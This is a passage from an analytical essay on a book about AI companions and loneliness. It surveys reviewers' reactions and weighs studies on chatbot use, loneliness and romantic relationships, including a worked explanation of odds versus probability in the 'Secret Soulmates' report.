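Most of this assumes that the lonely person has a family, neighbours or a friend to confide in. People without them may have little professional help either. According to NHS figures cited by the Bennett School of Public Policy (2025), 16,522 people had waited more than 18 months for mental health treatment, compared with 2,059 for planned physical care. The UK Council for Psychotherapy has argued that governments should develop public AI companions to meet some of this demand. But the constant availability and perfect recall that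 make these companions comforting also make users dependent on them, according to the Bennett School's article. Still, giving up a chatbot does not give a patient immediate access to a therapist. India would have that patient feel the loneliness in full first, which is hard advice for someone who is already ill.

Her remedy makes more sense as advice to people who are not especially lonely. They can host the block party and invite the neighbour who would never host one. Two readers responded in this spirit in unsigned comments under the After Babel essay. One, a parent who found SocialAI "absolutely bleak", describes a 14-year-old daughter, whose phone has strict limits, spending a weekend afternoon in the park with her friends. The other half-jokingly proposes a Scouts for adults, with merit badges for fixing things or hosting a party, and thinks the hard part would be getting people organised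 and committed.

The second reader is right that India's list lacks something like a weekly club, which gives a lonely person somewhere to go without having to invite anyone or wait for an invitation. Elise Brandon, who reviewed the book for Christianity Today, spent a few days camping with classmates, without phones, the week before her final exams. The trip was part of a university course, so nobody had to be popular to go, and she writes that they "discovered friendship like we'd never known".

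### What reviewers made of the book

The book's admirers largely accept its account of technology and loneliness. The Federalist's reviewer agrees that online friendships flatten, disappear or "turn into full-blown AI simulations". The Gospel Coalition's reviewer compares simulated love to an intravenous drip, which can lull people into thinking they have what they need even though "there is no someone there".

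*Systemic Problems Can Have Individual Solutions*, a review in Fairer Disputations, is also favourable, but the reviewer finds that India relies on extreme cases and wishes she had explained how she herself escaped it all.

The American Conservative's reviewer thinks India overstates the problem and treats a whole generation as one. "Not all zoomers," she objects, citing her own mortgage and two children. But she also says she had no smartphone until college, so her example fits India's argument fairly well. Her stronger objection is that India quotes girls' online posts without interviewing them, while arguing that people perform online. If India is right about that, a post about loneliness is poor evidence of how lonely its writer is.

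Hardly anyone was satisfied with the remedy, though reviewers disagreed about what was missing:

- **Action on companies.** Chicago Review of Books' *Exhaustive Research Gets Exhausting in “Girls®”* (2026) objects that telling girls to say "no" puts the burden back on them. Publishers Weekly wanted larger systemic change.
- **Parents.** Judy Gruen in Jewish Journal asks why nobody was limiting these girls' phone use or finding them other things to do.
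- **God.** The Gospel Coalition's reviewer likens India's non-religious faith to "an herbal remedy for cancer".
- **Any clear alternative.** Prospect's *21st-century girls* (2026), a partly sympathetic review, finds India more concerned with describing the damage than with what to do about it.

The charge of individualism fits the book's closing advice better than it fits the 2024 essay, where nearly every suggestion involves other people. India says less about the law than Haidt and Rausch, who complain in After Babel that social media companies never had to check children's ages. Although a law could keep children away from AI companions, it couldn't find them friends. The Fairer Disputations reviewer defends India on similar grounds, arguing that policy is badly suited to such personal needs.

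That defence was aimed at Dee, who eventually wrote about India by name. In a review for The Dispatch she called the book "vapid hand-wringing" and, according to Fairer Disputations, faulted it for offering flimsy individual solutions to a systemic problem. The criticism is consistent with her essay in The Blaze, because if AI companions are a symptom of isolation, people who give them up will still be isolated.

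## Does research support her claims?

India argues that AI companions relieve loneliness only briefly, keep their users away from other people and damage romantic relationships. Researchers have used experiments to test whether AI companions relieve loneliness, but most of the evidence of harm comes from surveys. These can show that users are lonelier or less settled than other people, but not why.

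### How long does the relief last?

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, assigned American adults, largely at random, to spend 15 minutes talking to a friendly chatbot called Jessie, talking to another person, using YouTube or doing nothing. Average loneliness, on a 100-point scale, fell from 33.5 to 26.8 among people who talked to Jessie and from 38.4 to 31.3 among those who talked to a person. It changed little among those who used YouTube and rose among those who did nothing.

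The groups were small, with 54 people talking to Jessie and 46 to a person, because about half of the 601 recruits failed a comprehension check. Most of those who failed got one confusing question wrong, and the results held when the researchers ignored that question. The human partner was also a stranger from the same paid-task website, so the study compared talking to Jessie with making small talk, not with talking to a friend.

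The researchers then ran a week-long version in which 314 people talked to an improved Jessie for 15 minutes every day, while a control group of 362 only answered the loneliness questions. The Jessie group's average loneliness score was 36.6 before a chat and 30.7 after it. But the control group averaged between 33 and 37 on the days for which the paper gives a figure, so the Jessie group was about as lonely before a chat as people without a chatbot. Each day's relief therefore seems to have worn off by the next. India would expect this, but relief can be worth having even if it lasts less than a day.

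In the Jessie group, 23% of people dropped out, compared with 14% in the control group, perhaps because daily chats took more effort than a short questionnaire. The results were similar when the analysis included the dropouts.

How much a chatbot reduces loneliness depends a good deal on its manner. In a further experiment with 1,381 people, Jessie lowered loneliness by 8.7 points, while a formal assistant built on the same model lowered it by 2.1. A bot that only did sums, grammar and unit conversions had no effect. Jessie's users felt far more "heard", and De Freitas and colleagues think this mainly explains the difference. This fits India's view that people value these products for their attentive, agreeable manner.

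These results are harder to apply to a lonely 15-year-old girl. The participants were about 40 on average, the researchers did not select them for loneliness, and Jessie was a friend, not a boyfriend. De Freitas and colleagues say the effect of much longer use is still an open question.

Talking to a person may also relieve loneliness more than talking to a chatbot. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a study in which texting an AI companion every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly chosen peer. The human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have helped them, and it is unclear whether the chatbot could remember earlier conversations.

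### What happens over a month or a year?

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 adults for four weeks. The researchers, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, asked everyone to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss impersonal topics, personal topics (such as what they were most grateful for) or anything they liked.

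By the end, participants were slightly less lonely on average but socialised slightly less. Every participant used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether it caused either change. Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could have caused them.

The trial can compare one way of using ChatGPT with another, and these differences were tiny. On a scale from 1 to 4, people assigned to a voice ended up 0.03 or 0.04 points less lonely than those assigned to text. People assigned personal topics, the closest to what a companion app offers, were 0.03 points lonelier than those who could talk about anything. They were also less emotionally dependent on the chatbot, which is the opposite of what India's argument would suggest.

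Even these comparisons may be distorted, because the researchers adjusted for time spent chatting, which the experiment itself had changed. People assigned the expressive voice talked for about six minutes a day, and people assigned text chatted for about four.

The finding closest to India's argument is that people who chose to spend longer on ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end of the experiment, socialised less and were more dependent on it. But the researchers did not randomly assign how long people used it, so this correlation does not show that longer use caused these outcomes.

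The link between chatbot use and loneliness could be due to selection, since people who are already lonely or unhappy in love may be more likely to turn to a chatbot. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, which deals with part of the problem, but they could not adjust for everything that happened during the month. If a woman's boyfriend leaves her in the second week, the breakup may well make her both talk to ChatGPT more and feel lonelier.

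The participants were also light users. They averaged just over five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes, far less than the 13-hour session India mentions. About 70% had never used a companion app.

A longer study in *Psychological Science*, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. Lonely people were more likely to turn to chatbots for company, according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026), and people who increased their use then tended to feel lonelier. The researchers also tracked breakups, house moves and other major events to make sure these did not explain the results.

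This is the best evidence for India's claim about what happens in the months after a chatbot comforts someone. It also supports Katherine Dee's view of AI companions as a symptom of isolation, because loneliness came before chatbot use for some people. But the researchers did not decide who used a chatbot, so a slow change that didn't count as a major event, such as a worsening illness, could have increased both loneliness and chatbot use.

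### Do chatbots take the place of people?

If AI companions commonly replaced friends, many of the young people who use them should have no close friends. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. The sample was 15,925 people, according to Век's *Исследование* (2026), a Russian news report. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship.

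Most young people who use AI as a companion must also have a strong in-person friendship. Even if all of the 7% without such a friendship used AI this way, they would make up only 7 of the 33 percentage points. The other 26 points, or nearly four in five companion users, would have a strong friendship in person. India wrote only that "some" young people have never known true friendship, however, and 7% is a lot of people.

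The same survey found that young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier. Gallup's researchers say they cannot tell whether loneliness led people to AI, AI affected their social lives, or something else explains the link. The survey also can't show whether a friendship has weakened, because someone who sees her best friend half as often as last year may still call the friendship strong.

Gallup's results on scrolling fit India's argument better. Six in ten respondents said they often or always scroll when they feel lonely, and those who did found it about as helpful as others found spending time with someone in person. Yet people with strong in-person friendships felt lonely less often, while the quality of online-only friendships made no comparable difference. This is close to India's idea of a comfort that helps for an evening but changes little. However, the results concern personalised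 feeds, which she includes among her imaginary worlds, not chatbots.

The best evidence that AI displaces human contact comes from an experiment that had little to do with AI companions. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The 14-day group became less lonely than the one-day group, met more people in person and spent more time socialising. They were still less lonely two weeks after resuming AI use.

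The effect on loneliness was small, and some participants may have expected to feel better because they knew they had given up ChatGPT. But because participants were randomly assigned, pre-existing differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the effect.

The reason for the change fits India's argument poorly. About 84% of the participants used AI mostly for productivity, and many had not been looking to it for comfort. Without it, they asked other people for help with things they would have given to ChatGPT. Someone who asks a chatbot how to mend a bicycle, for example, has one less reason to ring her brother. The closest India comes to this point is her memory of writing songs with friends. She puts far more weight on loneliness as a reason to go out. Zhao and colleagues did not test that, so their study doesn't show whether a man who gives up an AI girlfriend would ring a friend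 or just miss her.

General assistants can also encourage people to see each other. Fang and colleagues used an automated classifier on ChatGPT's messages and found that, in text conversations, about 15% suggested a social activity and 23% mentioned the value of human connection. Companies that depend on subscriptions to a companion app have less reason to make it do this.

None of these researchers measured whether people lose the ability to relate to each other, as India suggests. De Freitas and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that practice with a chatbot could make people less anxious and better at talking to strangers, but they leave it for future research.

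### What did "Secret Soulmates" measure?

India's evidence that AI partners harm relationships comes from the Wheatley Institute, which published "Secret Soulmates" with the Institute for Family Studies. Both organisations promote marriage and family life. They recruited their 2,431 young adults through the polling company Qualtrics, which used quotas to match the country's mix of sex, region and race. The sample was not random, because participants had signed up to take surveys. The final sample was 59% female and had an average age of 25.

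"Less likely to be in a stable relationship" here means that AI users were less likely to score high on a three-question scale of stability. It doesn't mean that they were more likely to be single, since everyone in the survey was dating, engaged or married. The researchers did not follow the couples to see who broke up.

The survey defined a romantic AI companion broadly, as a system designed to simulate romantic, sexual or emotional relationships. Many people used general assistants for this, most commonly ChatGPT. Respondents rated how frequently they did so from "never" to "often", which the authors believe means at least once a month. The 15% India cites are those who often chatted with such a companion. The results on relationships concern a narrower group, the 9% who often chatted and also often engaged in romantic or sexual role-play. The authors compared this group with everyone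 else, including occasional users of AI partners.

Their statistical models adjusted for age, sex, sexual orientation, education and religious attendance, but not for loneliness, mental health or how well the couple got on before either of them had an AI partner.

### Is it 46% lower odds or 46% lower probability?

The Wheatley Institute writes that regular use "lowered this likelihood by 46%". The report's own estimates show that this is a drop in the odds of having a highly stable relationship, though most readers will take it to mean a drop in probability. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. After the adjustments, 42.4% of the comparison group and 28.2% of regular users had a highly stable relationship. That gives odds of 0.74 (42.4 / 57.6) for the comparison group and 0.39 (28.2 / 71.8) for regular users. The regular users' odds are about 46%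 or 47% lower, depending on rounding, but their probability is only about a third lower.

The other two results follow the same pattern:

| Share with a high score for | Everyone else | Regular AI users | Change in odds | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | 42.4% | 28.2% | about −46% | −33% |
| Communication | 82.4% | 73.9% | −40% | −10% |
| Satisfaction | 49.3% | 56.9% | +36% | +15% |

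The choice of measure makes the most difference to the results on communication. About three-quarters of regular users still communicated well, though a "40% decrease in the likelihood" of doing so sounds much worse.

Suppose that 60% of non-users are in stable relationships. Their odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. If users' odds are 46% lower, they are 0.81, so about 45% of users are in stable relationships. If the probability were 46% lower instead, the figure would be 0.54 times 60%, or about 32%.

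### How selection could produce the gap

Either figure could arise even if AI partners had no effect on anyone. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 600 are in stable relationships and 400 are in shaky ones. If 5% of the first group (30 people) and 9% of the second (36 people) take up an AI partner, 30 of the 66 users, or 45%, are in stable relationships. If the second group's rate were 16% (64 people) instead, the share would fall to 32%. In both cases, just over 60% of the non-users are in stable relationships.

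People unhappy with their partners have a reason to turn to AI ones. The Wheatley Institute concedes that its survey, which questioned each person only once, can't show whether the unhappiness or the AI use came first. Yet it uses the heading "secret soulmates decrease the stability of real-life relationships". Interviewing the same couples before and after one member took up an AI partner would be a better test.

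The rest of the report is less negative than India's use of it suggests. Regular users were more likely to be highly satisfied with their relationships, mainly because they were happier with physical intimacy, and they had sex with their partners slightly more often. This fits poorly with her comparison to pornography, which relies on young people having less sex. The report suggests that the satisfaction is "fragile" because the chatbot lets couples avoid difficult conversations. That is possible, but the survey did not test it.

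Secrecy is a more plausible source of trouble. Of the regular users, 30% said their partner knew nothing about the AI companion, and others had told their partner about only some of their use. A partner who finds out may be more upset about the secrecy than about the chatbot.

The report also has some evidence for India's prediction that men would judge women by an app's standards. Among regular users, 63% of men and 53% of women wished that their partner behaved more like their AI companion. The report's figures need some care, because the share of regular users who agreed that it is easier to discuss feelings with the AI than with real people is 68% in the summary but 88% in the main text.

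### Do AI girlfriends affect how women see their bodies?

India predicted in 2023 that AI girlfriends would make women more insecure about their looks. The closest result in "Secret Soulmates" is that 62% of the men who regularly used AI companions wished their partner looked more like the AI. About 18% of the men surveyed often chatted with one, so that is roughly one in nine young men in relationships.

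A woman whose boyfriend feels this way might well notice. But neither the Wheatley Institute nor the other researchers asked women how they felt about their own bodies, so these studies offer no direct evidence for India's claim. Among women who regularly used AI companions, 40% also expressed this wish about their partners' looks.
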